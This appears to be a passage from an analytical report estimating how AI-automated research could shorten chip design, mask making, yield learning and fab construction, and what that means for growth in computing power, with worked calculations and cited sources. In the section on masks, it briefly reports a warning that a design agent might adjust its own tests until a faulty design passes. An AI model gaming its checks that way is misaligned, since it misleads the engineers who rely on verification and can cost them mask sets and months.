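The project takes about a third less time. If the first three stages took no time and the last two stayed the same, a third of the original time would remain (0.03 + 0.20 + 0.10). Wang invented these inputs to show how the arithmetic works, so they aren't a forecast. His example also ends once the chip is qualified, so it leaves out the ramp to volume production, where AI design tools would help least.

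### Masks and second versions

Mask making combines computation and physical work. Light blurs the finest patterns, so software distorts the shapes on the mask until they print correctly. Machines then write the patterns onto the mask, and engineers inspect and repair it.

Nvidia sells software called cuLitho that does mask computations on GPUs. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have reported that GPUs make some of these computations 40 to 60 times faster, according to Wang. If four weeks of a ten-week job were computation, a 40-fold speed-up would cut the job to about six weeks. Most of the remaining time would be physical work.

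AI could save far more by preventing mistakes. When the first chips have a serious fault, the designer has to correct it, pay for new masks and wait for new wafers. A full second version takes about seven months at the usual pace. (If only the wiring needs to change, the fab can use wafers that it set aside before the wiring layers, which is faster.)

Chips often need a second version. In a 2026 survey by the software company Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, only 5 percent of respondents said their chip had worked well enough to skip another manufacturing round, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports that the survey's lead researcher warned against blaming the decline on a single cause. Chips may have become harder to design, for example. But there is no sign in these figures that AI tools have started to prevent many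 of the extra rounds.

A second version of Jalapeño, about 25 percent more efficient than the first, was in the fab by August 2026. So designers also use extra rounds to improve chips that already work.

The expected delay from extra versions is:

delay = average number of extra versions × time per version

If a chip needs an average of 1.5 extra versions and each takes seven months, the average delay is 10.5 months. If AI found enough faults before tape-out to reduce the average to 0.5 extra versions, the delay would fall to 3.5 months without the fab working any faster.

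Automated chip design needs reliable checks. Wang warns that an agent may adjust its own tests until a faulty design passes, and he wants people to control the final criteria. Synopsys also expects people to keep making the most important approvals. MLSysBook, an online textbook, puts the cost of a leading-edge mask set in the tens of millions of dollars, spent before anyone has measured a wafer. Losing a mask set and another seven months would be far worse than spending a few days on human review.

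### The yield-learning loop

A new chip on an established process benefits from what the fab has already learned. On a new process, engineers also have to raise the yield by repeatedly running wafers, measuring them, inferring why dies fail and adjusting the process.

Suppose a pass through the fab takes 16 weeks, measurement takes two, inference takes four, and adjusting the process takes two. Each round then takes 24 weeks, and four rounds take 96 weeks, or about 22 months. That is within the Samsung engineer's range of one to two years.

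| What changes | Calculation (weeks) | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 24 | 96 | – |
| Inference becomes instant | 4 × 20 | 80 | 17% |
| Inference is instant and two rounds are enough | 2 × 20 | 40 | 58% |
| The same, and wafers pass through the fab in half the time | 2 × 12 | 24 | 75% |

Drawing conclusions instantly saves only four months because engineers spend most of each round waiting. Halving the number of rounds saves another nine. AI that draws better conclusions from each batch of wafers, and so needs fewer rounds, would therefore save more time than AI that draws the same conclusions faster.

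The best evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments comes from a contest that Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research described in *Nature* in 2023. Engineers and algorithms competed to develop a process for etching a deep, narrow hole. They chose settings such as gas flows and power levels, and a computer simulation calculated the shape of the resulting hole. Each experiment had a price, and the goal was to reach the target shape at the lowest total cost.

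The best engineer needed $105,000. The algorithms, which started without any knowledge of etching, beat that result in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, but they were very good at the final adjustments. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm took over partway through, the total cost fell by about half.

The contest supports the idea that better inference can halve the number of experiments, at least for a single step. It is weaker evidence about whole processes, in which hundreds of steps interact. It also measured cost rather than time. Ten wafers processed in one batch cost more than one wafer, but engineers don't wait ten times as long for the results. On the other hand, the algorithms were given no knowledge of chemistry or physics, while today's AI models could start with much of what the engineer knew.

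Results from working fabs are more modest. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that links AI in fab operations to 3 to 5 percent more output from equipment in selected uses. Even that may not produce more chips if the bottleneck is at another step. AI could also reduce testing. In a study by the chipmaker NXP, researchers proposed dropping 42 to 74 percent of the tests for some chips. The share of testing time saved could be smaller, since the dropped tests may be the quick ones. A chipmaker also has to make sure it doesn't ship more faulty chips.

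### Ways around the wait

Engineers can sometimes avoid waiting for a complete wafer by using a *short loop*, in which they run a test wafer through only the steps they want to study and measure it right away. If a problem arises within 40 of 1,000 steps, they may have an answer in days or weeks. In the example above, if two of the four rounds were short loops that each took three weeks in the fab, and inference was instant, the total would fall to 54 weeks (2 × 20 + 2 × 7).

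Short loops can miss faults that depend on distant steps. In the Samsung engineer's example, a change at step 50 causes a defect at step 350, which a loop that stopped at step 90 would miss. AI could help engineers decide which problems they can resolve with a short loop and which need a complete wafer.

Fabs can also let urgent wafers skip the queues. A wafer spends much of its time in a fab waiting for machines that are busy with other wafers, because fabs keep their expensive machines running as much as possible. A standard approximation from queueing theory shows how quickly the waits grow:

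waiting time = processing time × variability × u/(1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of time a machine is busy, and variability measures how irregularly wafers arrive and how much processing times differ. If the variability is one-third and the machine is busy 90 percent of the time, a wafer waits three hours for a one-hour step. If the machine is busy 80 percent of the time, the wait drops to 80 minutes. If every step behaved this way, running machines 80 percent of the time instead of 90 would shorten a 16-week pass to a little over nine weeks and reduce the fab's output by 11 percent.

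A few priority lots, which go to the front of every queue, could move even faster without much loss of output. This works only while most wafers have no priority, so a fab can use it for first chips and process development but not for everything it makes. Priority wafers also compete with production for machine time. TSMC expects to run its 3-nanometer lines beyond their nominal capacity in late 2026, which makes the queues longer and each priority lot more expensive.

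Simulation can replace some test wafers. Engineers use *technology computer-aided design* (TCAD) to model how process steps shape a transistor and how the transistor then behaves. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *TCAD For GPUs And GPUs For TCAD*, these simulations reduce the number of prototypes by finding problems early, and GPUs make them much faster. The models still need measurements from real wafers, and they are least reliable for a new process because few measurements exist. But even a simulation too inaccurate to predict yield can help engineers save wafers for better ideas if it rules out nine of every ten bad ones.

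Engineers can also test several ideas in the same round. They often divide a batch of wafers and give each group a slightly different treatment. Chip designers could tape out two versions of a risky circuit and keep the one that works. Both methods save time but cost more, which fits Negele's finding that companies could spend more to work faster. AI would make both methods more useful, because it could propose more good variants and interpret all the results at once.

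### Which months are thinking and which are waiting

The table estimates how long a new AI chip would take on an existing process if it needed one extra version. The first column uses typical times. In the second column, AI makes design three times as fast, halves debugging time and saves a month of mask computation per version. In the third column, better verification also makes the second version unnecessary, and priority lots save another two months. These are rough guesses, but they show how the total time is divided among the steps.

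| Months | Today | Faster thinking | Faster thinking and less waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Debugging | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second version | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Qualification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total before the ramp | 37 | 22 | 14 |

Today, design and debugging take 20 of the project's 37 months. That time is mostly thinking, though some is computer time for layout and simulation. Faster thinking alone cuts the project to 22 months, 15 of which are mostly waiting. The next large saving comes from avoiding a second version of the chip.

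Yield learning on a new process, by contrast, is mostly physical work. In the earlier example, engineers spent only 16 of 96 weeks on inference, and physical work took the other 80. Automated research would therefore speed up new chip designs sooner than new manufacturing processes.

The 14 months in the last column could fall further. OpenAI claims to have designed Jalapeño in nine months with the AI of 2025, so six months for design may be too cautious for much better AI. The three months for qualification depend partly on how much risk a buyer accepts. A company that runs its own data centers could install chips before it finishes the longest stress tests and replace the ones that fail. Wafer production would be harder to speed up, because even without queues, wafers have to go through hundreds of steps, most of which can't start until the previous one has finished.

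## Workers, robots and money in a faster build-out

If AI made chip design and factory planning almost free, companies would still need skilled people to build and maintain fabs, machines to put in them, and someone to pay for capacity that might later stand idle. An AI can work out why a vacuum pump failed, but a person or a capable robot still has to replace the pump.

### How tight a limit skilled labor sets

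Negele and colleagues conclude that expanding AI chip manufacturing will probably provide no more than 10³⁶ operations of cumulative computing capacity by 2034, because of a shortage of skilled people. This figure is presumably the total that all AI chips could compute by then if they ran constantly.

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 6 × 10²² a year. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would need almost 800,000 years to reach the limit of 10³⁶ operations. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold every year from 2026 through 2034, it could do about 5 × 10³³ operations in that time, or half a percent of the limit. To reach the limit by the end of 2034, the stock would have to grow nearly fivefold every year.

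Energy would probably run out first. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a calculation for chips that do 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, roughly 50 times as many as an H100. These chips could do 8 × 10³⁴ operations with about as much energy as the whole world uses in a year. At that rate, 10³⁶ operations would take more than 12 years.

We can therefore infer little from the limit about whether a labor shortage will slow compute growth below its present pace. The limit does make it less likely that transformative AI will arrive soon if it needs far more computation than the limit allows. In the debate over the 2043 forecast, one author guessed that training an early AGI might take up to 3 × 10³⁵ operations, which would still be within the limit. Negele and colleagues themselves consider a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible.

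The mechanism matters more than the number. Experienced people have to train newcomers, so a skilled workforce can grow only so fast. Suppose one in five experienced technicians trains others, each trainer takes two newcomers at a time, and training lasts two years. Ignoring retirements, the workforce can then grow by 20 percent a year:

0.2 (share who train) × 2 (newcomers each) ÷ 2 (years) = 0.2

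If AI instruction halved training time and let each trainer supervise four newcomers, the workforce could grow by 80 percent a year. AI could also do much of the engineers' work. So the more a shortage of skilled labor limits chip production, the more production should grow once AI can train or replace workers.

### Technicians, builders and robots

American forecasts put the coming shortage of chip workers at 157,000, according to Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem*. That total combines very different jobs, since a fab employs engineers and scientists, technicians who maintain the machines and the building, and production workers. CSET's *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* argues that workers often lack experience with a particular job, not only formal education. Training by AI could help with this, since a technician who already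 knows pumps might learn a new machine in weeks with an expert AI system watching and advising.

Moving wafers is the fab work that needs people least. Vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and robot arms inside the machines handle the wafers. People do the work that varies from job to job, such as repairs. When a machine drifts out of tolerance, they open it, find the worn part, replace it without letting in dust, and test the machine before it goes back into service. A Samsung engineer writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that fabs are already short of people for these repairs.

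Construction needs far more hands, but only for a few years. American chipmakers compete with home builders and other industries for everyone from earthwork specialists to electricians, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. McKinsey also found that electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems often arrived late even when companies had ordered them well in advance. TSMC blamed a lack of specialized labor when it postponed its first Arizona fab from late 2024 to 2025, as the Daily Tribune reported. (The fab reached volume production in late 2024 after all.)

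Better planning can save some of this labor. McKinsey reports that a shared digital platform that showed managers where problems were developing helped cut eight weeks from the schedule of one recent fab project. That would be about 8 percent of a typical 24-month American construction phase, though McKinsey sells this kind of advice and had reason to pick a project where it worked. McKinsey also recommends software that compares many possible construction sequences, given the available crews, space and equipment. AI could be good at both spotting problems and comparing sequences.

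Prefabrication could save more. A factory can assemble cleanroom sections, utility units or concrete parts while crews are still preparing the site. This requires fewer workers on site and moves work to a controlled place, where robots work much better than they do around mud and scaffolding. But builders have to settle the design early and manage several small factories and their deliveries. AI planning might make this coordination much easier.

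Robots that could take over the remaining work on site are at an early stage. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla said in October 2026 that a new line in Fremont, California, was making the first Optimus humanoid robots good enough for a real product. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practice tasks, because it lacks the kind of data its cars collect on the road. UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects production to take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. He hopes to solve the remaining problems, especially with the hands, by the end of 2027, and then sell the robots for dangerous, repetitive work.

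Repairing a lithography machine is rarely repetitive and takes very good hands, so robots are a better fit for some construction work. If they became good enough at it, their supply would hardly limit construction. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took about 7,000 construction workers, according to the Taipei Times (2024). A robot that worked as fast as a person for three times as many hours could replace three workers, so about 2,300 robots could replace all 7,000. Tesla's line would make that many in less than a day at its target rate.

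Robots will be useless for building fabs until they learn the work, but they could be plentiful within a year or two after that. How soon they can reliably weld pipes and pull cable therefore matters more than Forethought's estimates of how fast robot factories could multiply. Tesla's progress up to late 2026 is no evidence that robots can do this yet, and Musk has missed many of his own target dates.

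### What fast builds skipped and what they paid for

xAI, Musk's AI company, built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days without waiting for better robots. It had received quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. It avoided most of the construction by taking over a factory that Electrolux had closed in 2020, and it worked on the building, power, cooling and computers at the same time. Deploying the 100,000 chips took 19 days, as Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports. xAI then doubled the number of chips in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

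The old factory had only 15 megawatts of power, while 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. xAI filled the gap partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center argued that the turbines lacked the proper air permits, and the Environmental Protection Agency has since clarified that such turbines need them, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*.

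In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over 27 turbines that power its next data center, Colossus 2. It seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026), or about $45 million for one violation lasting a whole year. That would hardly deter a company in a hurry, since Colossus 2 will probably cost tens of billions of dollars, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* estimates. If the NAACP is right, xAI built faster partly by exposing people living nearby to dirtier air.

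Colossus is also a poor guide to fabs because its 122 days don't include making the chips, which Nvidia and its suppliers had already done. A fab's most important equipment is its lithography machines, which nobody keeps in stock. Fabs are also less tolerant of faults, since slightly dirty air ruins the chips, whereas a data center still works with a few faulty servers. Colossus was built unusually fast even for a very large data center. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power at between 1 and 3.6 years.

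TSMC's Kumamoto fab is a better comparison. The local town set aside the land in 2018, and the Japanese government kept checking that work was on schedule. The contractor, Kajima, drew workers from all over the country with above-average pay and ready-made housing. Kajima broke ground in April 2022 and finished the building at the end of 2023, sooner than the two years TSMC had asked for, according to DIGITIMES.

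Mass production began only in December 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). That was 32 months after groundbreaking, even though the fab uses old, well-understood 12 to 28 nanometer processes. VerWey's average for Japanese fabs was 19 months, though many of those were probably smaller. The extra cranes and workers did little to shorten the year between finishing the building and starting mass production. A country building ten fabs at once also couldn't send nearly all its cranes to each one.

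Kajima worked even harder on a fab for Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that wants to make leading-edge chips. Fortune (2024) reports that Kajima put heated tents over large parts of the snowy site so work could continue through the winter. Kajima kept people there around the clock, even though night and weekend work cost at least 25 percent more.

That premium is small compared with what a fab can earn. Suppose labor on the site costs $2 billion and two-thirds of the hours fall at night or on weekends. A 25 percent premium on those hours adds about $330 million. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month and sells each for $20,000 brings in $400 million a month. Only part of that is profit, but opening even a few months sooner would probably cover the extra wages. American builders who don't work at night therefore seem to be held back by a lack of workers or permission rather than by the extra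 wages.

The United States did something similar on a much larger scale when it built about 2,700 Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The first took 244 days to build, and the average eventually fell to about 42. The government paid for new shipyards, which welded large sections in advance and then joined them. Many hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two, partly because the steel became brittle in cold water and welding let cracks spread.

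The planners also gave the Liberty ships an old-fashioned type of steam engine, because modern turbines were the scarcest component and the navy needed them. Chipmakers can make a similar substitution only by using older processes that need little or no EUV lithography, and those processes provide much less computing power per wafer. The Liberty ships are therefore good evidence that practice and prefabrication can speed up assembly nearly sixfold, but weaker evidence about a product whose hardest part comes from a single company.

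### Terafab

Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are attempting a crash program for chips. They plan a complex called Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, which would make and package processors and memory. In October 2026 Musk said the target was volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but he put "big error bars" on the date, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

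It isn't quite clear when construction started. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that a construction data firm listed the $16.8 billion first phase as starting in October. But in early December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that the construction window was only just opening and that SpaceX had filed for permits.

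Musk's date leaves 19 to 24 months from groundbreaking to volume production. That is about as fast as experienced builders and chipmakers manage in Taiwan, but Musk's companies have never run a leading-edge fab. If Terafab took as long as the Kumamoto fab, it would reach volume production in mid-2029. Its process would also be far harder than Kumamoto's, since Musk has said he wants to make 2-nanometer chips. Intel has joined the project, but the companies haven't explained what Intel will do.

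Terafab's schedule may depend on when SpaceX can get lithography machines. A new customer probably waits "a couple of years" for an EUV machine, according to Stacy Rasgon, an analyst quoted in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026). If SpaceX ordered machines when Musk presented the plan in March 2026, they would arrive around March 2028 and be ready for use that summer, but if it ordered them in October, they wouldn't be ready until early 2029. When an analyst asked Musk in October whether SpaceX had placed orders, he didn't answer directly, but he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries.

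Musk's longer-term goal for Terafab would strain ASML much more. He has talked about starting with 100,000 wafers a month and growing to a million. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and a machine averages 170 an hour, or about 120,000 a month, Terafab would need about 16 machines at first and more than 160 later. The larger number is more than ASML expects to ship to all its customers in 2028.

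The money is not all in place either. SpaceX told the county in May that it would invest $55 billion and might raise that to $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). In October, SpaceX and Tesla still hadn't decided how to divide the cost. The first evidence of progress should come in May or June 2027, when Musk hopes to have a simple memory test chip working at a smaller research fab in Austin. A working chip would prove that the equipment functions, but it would be little help in predicting yield at 100,000 wafers a month.

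Musk also says Terafab may be needed to make Optimus robots in large numbers, so those robots are unlikely to do much of the work of building it.

### Why chipmakers hold back

Musk decided to build his own fab partly because he thinks chipmakers are too cautious. Van Gerven quotes him as saying, "There's a maximum rate at which Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others are comfortable expanding." They are cautious because chip demand has repeatedly boomed and crashed, and an idle fab costs nearly as much to own as a busy one.

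Memory makers suffered the most in the last bust. In October 2022, SK Hynix announced that it would cut investment by more than half the next year, and Micron also made deep cuts. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. SK Hynix still lost 7.7 trillion won on its operations in 2023, so the cuts made sense for the company even though the world now has too little memory. According to McKinsey, several chipmakers faced the same dilemma and slowed their spending even though they expected strong long-term demand.

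A simple calculation shows why a chipmaker might turn down a fab that will probably make money. Suppose the fab earns a total profit of $10 billion if demand stays strong and loses $15 billion if demand collapses. The chipmaker breaks even on average when:

chance of strong demand = loss ÷ (loss + profit) = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

If the chipmaker thinks the chance is only 50 percent, it won't build. Now suppose a customer pays part of the cost in advance. The payment counts toward the customer's later orders, but the chipmaker keeps the money if the customer cancels.

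| Payment in advance | Loss if demand collapses | Chance of strong demand needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 60% |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 33% |

If a customer paid $10 billion in advance, even a fairly pessimistic chipmaker would build more capacity. A long contract requiring the customer to pay for a minimum number of wafers has a similar effect, as long as the customer can still pay if demand collapses. An AI company that depends on new investment might not be able to. Both arrangements move the risk to the buyer, who is usually more optimistic about AI and loses more from a shortage.

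SK Hynix's customers have offered to pay for new lines and even for EUV machines, which suggests that buyers are willing to take on this risk. But the money has to reach the whole supply chain, because paying a memory maker doesn't help if Zeiss still fears a fall in orders for EUV mirrors. AI could draft and negotiate such contracts quickly, though someone with the authority to risk billions would still have to sign them.

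Visible returns from automated research would raise everyone's estimate of future demand. In the example, a chipmaker that became 90 percent sure of strong demand would build without advance payment. Epoch AI's argument that investors will approve only one tenfold increase at a time would also be much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats continued investment as a major uncertainty for the next few years, so better evidence of returns could make a large difference.

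TSMC's recent history is a reason for doubt. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024 while demand for AI chips grew rapidly, and Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* calls the company a "de facto brake" on the AI build-out. TSMC has no close rival in leading-edge chips, so customers mostly have to wait if it builds too little, whereas TSMC itself pays for any empty fabs. Better evidence of demand doesn't change these incentives, though competition from Intel, Samsung or Terafab might.

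A fab also has to earn money for many years, so a chipmaker cares less about whether AI is valuable today than about whether customers will still want as many chips in five years. Automated research could make demand harder to predict. If AI developed software that did the same work with a tenth of the chips, AI companies might run ten times as much AI on the same number of chips, or they might cancel orders.

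Chipmakers responded to the AI boom by starting many new fabs and speeding up others. But much of that response came three or more years after ChatGPT's release, which is as long as it takes to build a fab. If the results of automated research convinced chipmakers within six months, they could save more time than any improvement in construction has saved so far.

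## What the lead times imply for the growth of computing power

The amount of new computing power that chip companies sell each year is the product of three things:

new compute per year = leading-edge wafers × AI's share of them × compute per wafer

AI's share can't go above 100 percent, so long-run growth has to come from the other two.

Dean (2025) split up growth in a similar way in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He expected wafer production to grow 1.1-fold a year through 2027 and AI's share to grow 1.5-fold, which would give AI 1.65 times as many wafers each year. In 2025 AI got about 1.5 times as many, but nearly all of the gain came from higher production.

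### Why shorter lead times help less than they seem to

Suppose the chip industry uses its existing capacity to pay for new capacity. Each year it orders a fraction *r* of what it already has, and every order takes *L* years to arrive. If the industry grows at a steady rate *g*, then:

g = r × e^(−gL)

The capacity that arrives today comes from orders that the industry placed *L* years ago, when it was smaller and could afford less. The term e^(−gL) is its size at that time relative to its size now. If *r* is 1, so that the industry orders as much capacity each year as it already has, the formula gives:

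| Lead time (L) | g | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.30 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 76% | 1.2 years |
| None | 1.00 | 172% | 0.7 years |

Cutting the lead time by three-quarters, from four years to one, shortens the doubling time by less than half. A shorter lead time makes the industry grow faster, but with faster growth each remaining year of delay holds growth back more, because the industry was smaller relative to its current size when it placed the orders now arriving.

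At today's slower growth, a chipmaker's willingness to place larger orders matters at least as much as how fast it can build. If wafer output grows 20 percent a year with a lead time of four years, *r* is about 0.38. Halving the lead time would raise growth to 27 percent, doubling the orders instead would raise it to 30 percent, and doing both would raise it to 44 percent.

The formula leaves out what happens just after lead times fall. If new orders suddenly took two years instead of four, they would arrive together with the last of the old ones, causing a one-time jump in capacity. But suppliers would have to deliver far more machines than usual while the two sets of orders overlapped, and ASML probably couldn't.

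The formula also uses a single delay for the whole supply chain and assumes that the industry pays in full when it orders. In practice, builders pay gradually, which roughly halves the effective delay in Binder's model.

The money also doesn't all come from the chip industry's own earnings. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Borrowing lets these companies buy more than they otherwise could, but lenders will eventually want returns.

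### Three cases over five years

The projection below assumes that AI automates research at the start of 2028, shortly before OpenAI's target date. It is this report's own calculation, not a published forecast, and several of its inputs are guesses. It compares 2032 with 2027 in three cases: fabs take as long to build as they do today, lead times halve, or robots build fabs.

- **Wafers, today's schedule:** Output grows 20 percent a year, about what ASML's planned deliveries allow if each wafer needs 10 percent more exposures every year. (Output of 3 to 5 nanometer wafers grew about 50 percent in 2025, but much of that came from earlier investments.)
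- **Wafers, lead times halved:** Growth stays at 20 percent for two years, because the orders behind that capacity predate the automation. It then rises to 27 percent, as in the formula.
- **Wafers, robots build fabs:** Robots need about two years to learn the work and another to finish their first fabs, so until 2030 this case is the same as the one with halved lead times. Growth then jumps to 76 percent, the formula's result for a one-year lead time and an *r* of 1.
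- **AI's share:** It doubles from 40 percent in 2027 to 80 percent in 2030 and stays there. The 40 percent is a guess, since AI will take most of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2027 but far fewer of the others.
- **Compute per wafer:** It grows 1.4-fold a year. That is less than the long-run 1.6-fold for performance per chip, because designers have almost run out of gains from using fewer bits.

| | Today's schedule | Lead times halved | Robots build fabs |
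|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer growth in 2028 and 2029 | 20% a year | 20% a year | 20% a year |
| Wafer growth in 2030 | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Wafer growth in 2031 and 2032 | 20% a year | 27% a year | 76% a year |
| Wafers, 2032 relative to 2027 | 2.5× | 2.9× | 5.7× |
| AI's share | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Compute per wafer | 5.4× | 5.4× | 5.4× |
| **New compute sold in 2032** | **27×** | **32×** | **61×** |
| Installed compute at the end of 2032 | 36× | 41× | 62× |
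| EUV machines ASML would have to ship in 2032 | 300 | 420 | 1,400 |

Halving lead times adds less than a fifth to the compute sold in 2032. Robots more than double that amount, but nearly all of their effect comes in the last two years. In 2030 the cases differ by only about 6 percent.

Sales grow more slowly in all three cases than they do now. Epoch AI found that sales were growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by 98 over five years. On today's schedule, growth falls from 2.1-fold a year to 1.7-fold once AI's share stops rising. In the robot case, growth returns to about 2.5-fold a year in 2031 and 2032.

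The result depends much more on compute per wafer than on lead times. If compute per wafer grew 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, sales would rise 52-fold on today's schedule, 62-fold with halved lead times and 119-fold with robots. Automated research could therefore increase computing power more by keeping chip designs on their historical trend than by halving the time it takes to build a fab.

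The installed compute in the table assumes that sales grew 2.5-fold a year before 2028 and that no chips retire. If 30 percent of chips retired each year, as *GATE* assumes, the stock would still grow 32-fold on today's schedule. (*GATE* takes this rate from a supercomputer whose GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing.)

The number of EUV machines each case requires shows how demanding it is. The estimates are based on new machines processing 260 wafers an hour and exposures per wafer continuing to rise by 10 percent a year. ASML expects to ship about 120 machines in 2028, so even today's schedule requires it to raise output by about a quarter every year after that. The robot case requires more than ten times as many machines as in 2028, which is plausible only if robots also help to make the machines and their mirrors, or if AI finds a way to print chips with far fewer exposures.

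A shortage of robots is less likely to be the obstacle. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. At that rate, they would make about a million in 2028. The trend starts from a tiny base and may not last, but even a small fraction of a million robots could staff many construction sites if they could do the work.

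High-bandwidth memory (HBM) could keep growth well below the table's figures. SK Hynix's plans imply 30 to 40 percent more HBM wafers each year. If each wafer also held 10 percent more memory every year, HBM output would grow six- to ninefold by 2032. On today's schedule, chips would then have about a quarter as much HBM per unit of compute. If designers couldn't accept that, more processor wafers would be of little use. Memory makers could exceed these plans, though, if they expected more demand.

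### How published models treat fabs

*GATE* has no construction delay at all. In the model, the world can expand its computing power as fast as it likes, but the cost rises steeply with speed. If *x* is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the cost relative to an unhurried purchase is:

cost multiple = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

The timescale *a* is two years by default, based on VerWey's construction times for fabs. The exponent χ is 4 by default, within a range of 3 to 5. With a timescale of two years, the multiples are:

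| Compute added in a year | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the stock | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 100% (the stock doubles) | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% (the stock triples) | 10 | 39 | 156 |

At ten times the normal price, the world could almost triple its stock in a year if the exponent χ were 3, but increase it by only about two-thirds if χ were 5. The choice of exponent is mostly a judgment. *GATE* uses 2 for ordinary capital and assumes a much higher exponent for chips because their supply chain is so complex.

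The default looks too steep for recent years, because the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and buyers paid far less than 39 times the normal price. Steep costs will be more realistic once AI companies have taken most of the leading-edge wafers and have to wait for new fabs.

On the other hand, a model without delays overstates what investment can achieve, since no amount of spending could get a new fab into production this year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that *GATE* doesn't explicitly model steps that have to happen one after another, and doubts the model's conclusion that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI right away.

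Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which he built before his work on the industrial explosion, does include a delay. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent. AI gradually automates the research that improves software and hardware. Wafers aren't a separate factor, so chip supply affects the result mainly through price and spending.

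In Davidson's model, a better chip becomes available one year after it is designed. He got this figure by averaging over improvements that existing fabs can make almost immediately and others that require a new fab. His cautious setting is 2.5 years, his estimate of how long it takes to build a fab. When a reader pointed out that ASML might also have to build factories, Davidson agreed that the delay could be considerably longer, which would make software more important relative to hardware. He added that manufacturers would need further months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter worldwide.

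The delay is important because the transition is so short. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. With a one-year delay, hardware ideas from the first two years could arrive in time to contribute, but with a 2.5-year delay, only those from the first six months could.

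With its original settings, Davidson's model put artificial general intelligence in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. However, this faster progress came while AI companies could still get more chips without new fabs.

The *AI Futures Model* focuses on how fast AI can speed up software research. It treats compute as an input whose growth slows over time, and it leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production. But assuming slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff pushed back its date for AI that codes better than people by about a year, compared with the group's earlier model.

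Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the model's results by hand to account for the hardware it leaves out. With his settings, the model gives a 43 percent chance that superintelligence follows fully automated coding within three years, and he raises this to 60 percent. He raises the chance of a transition in less than a year only from 26 to 30 percent. His two main reasons for the increases are that AI may automate hardware and the wider economy, and that it may shift to research that needs less compute.

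The three-case projection supports only part of that correction. Even with robots, chip production grows hardly faster in the first three years than on today's schedule. Better chips from existing fabs could arrive within that time, so a larger correction makes more sense for hardware research than for production. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments prevented it. Fabs whose construction started after AI automated research would contribute little by then.

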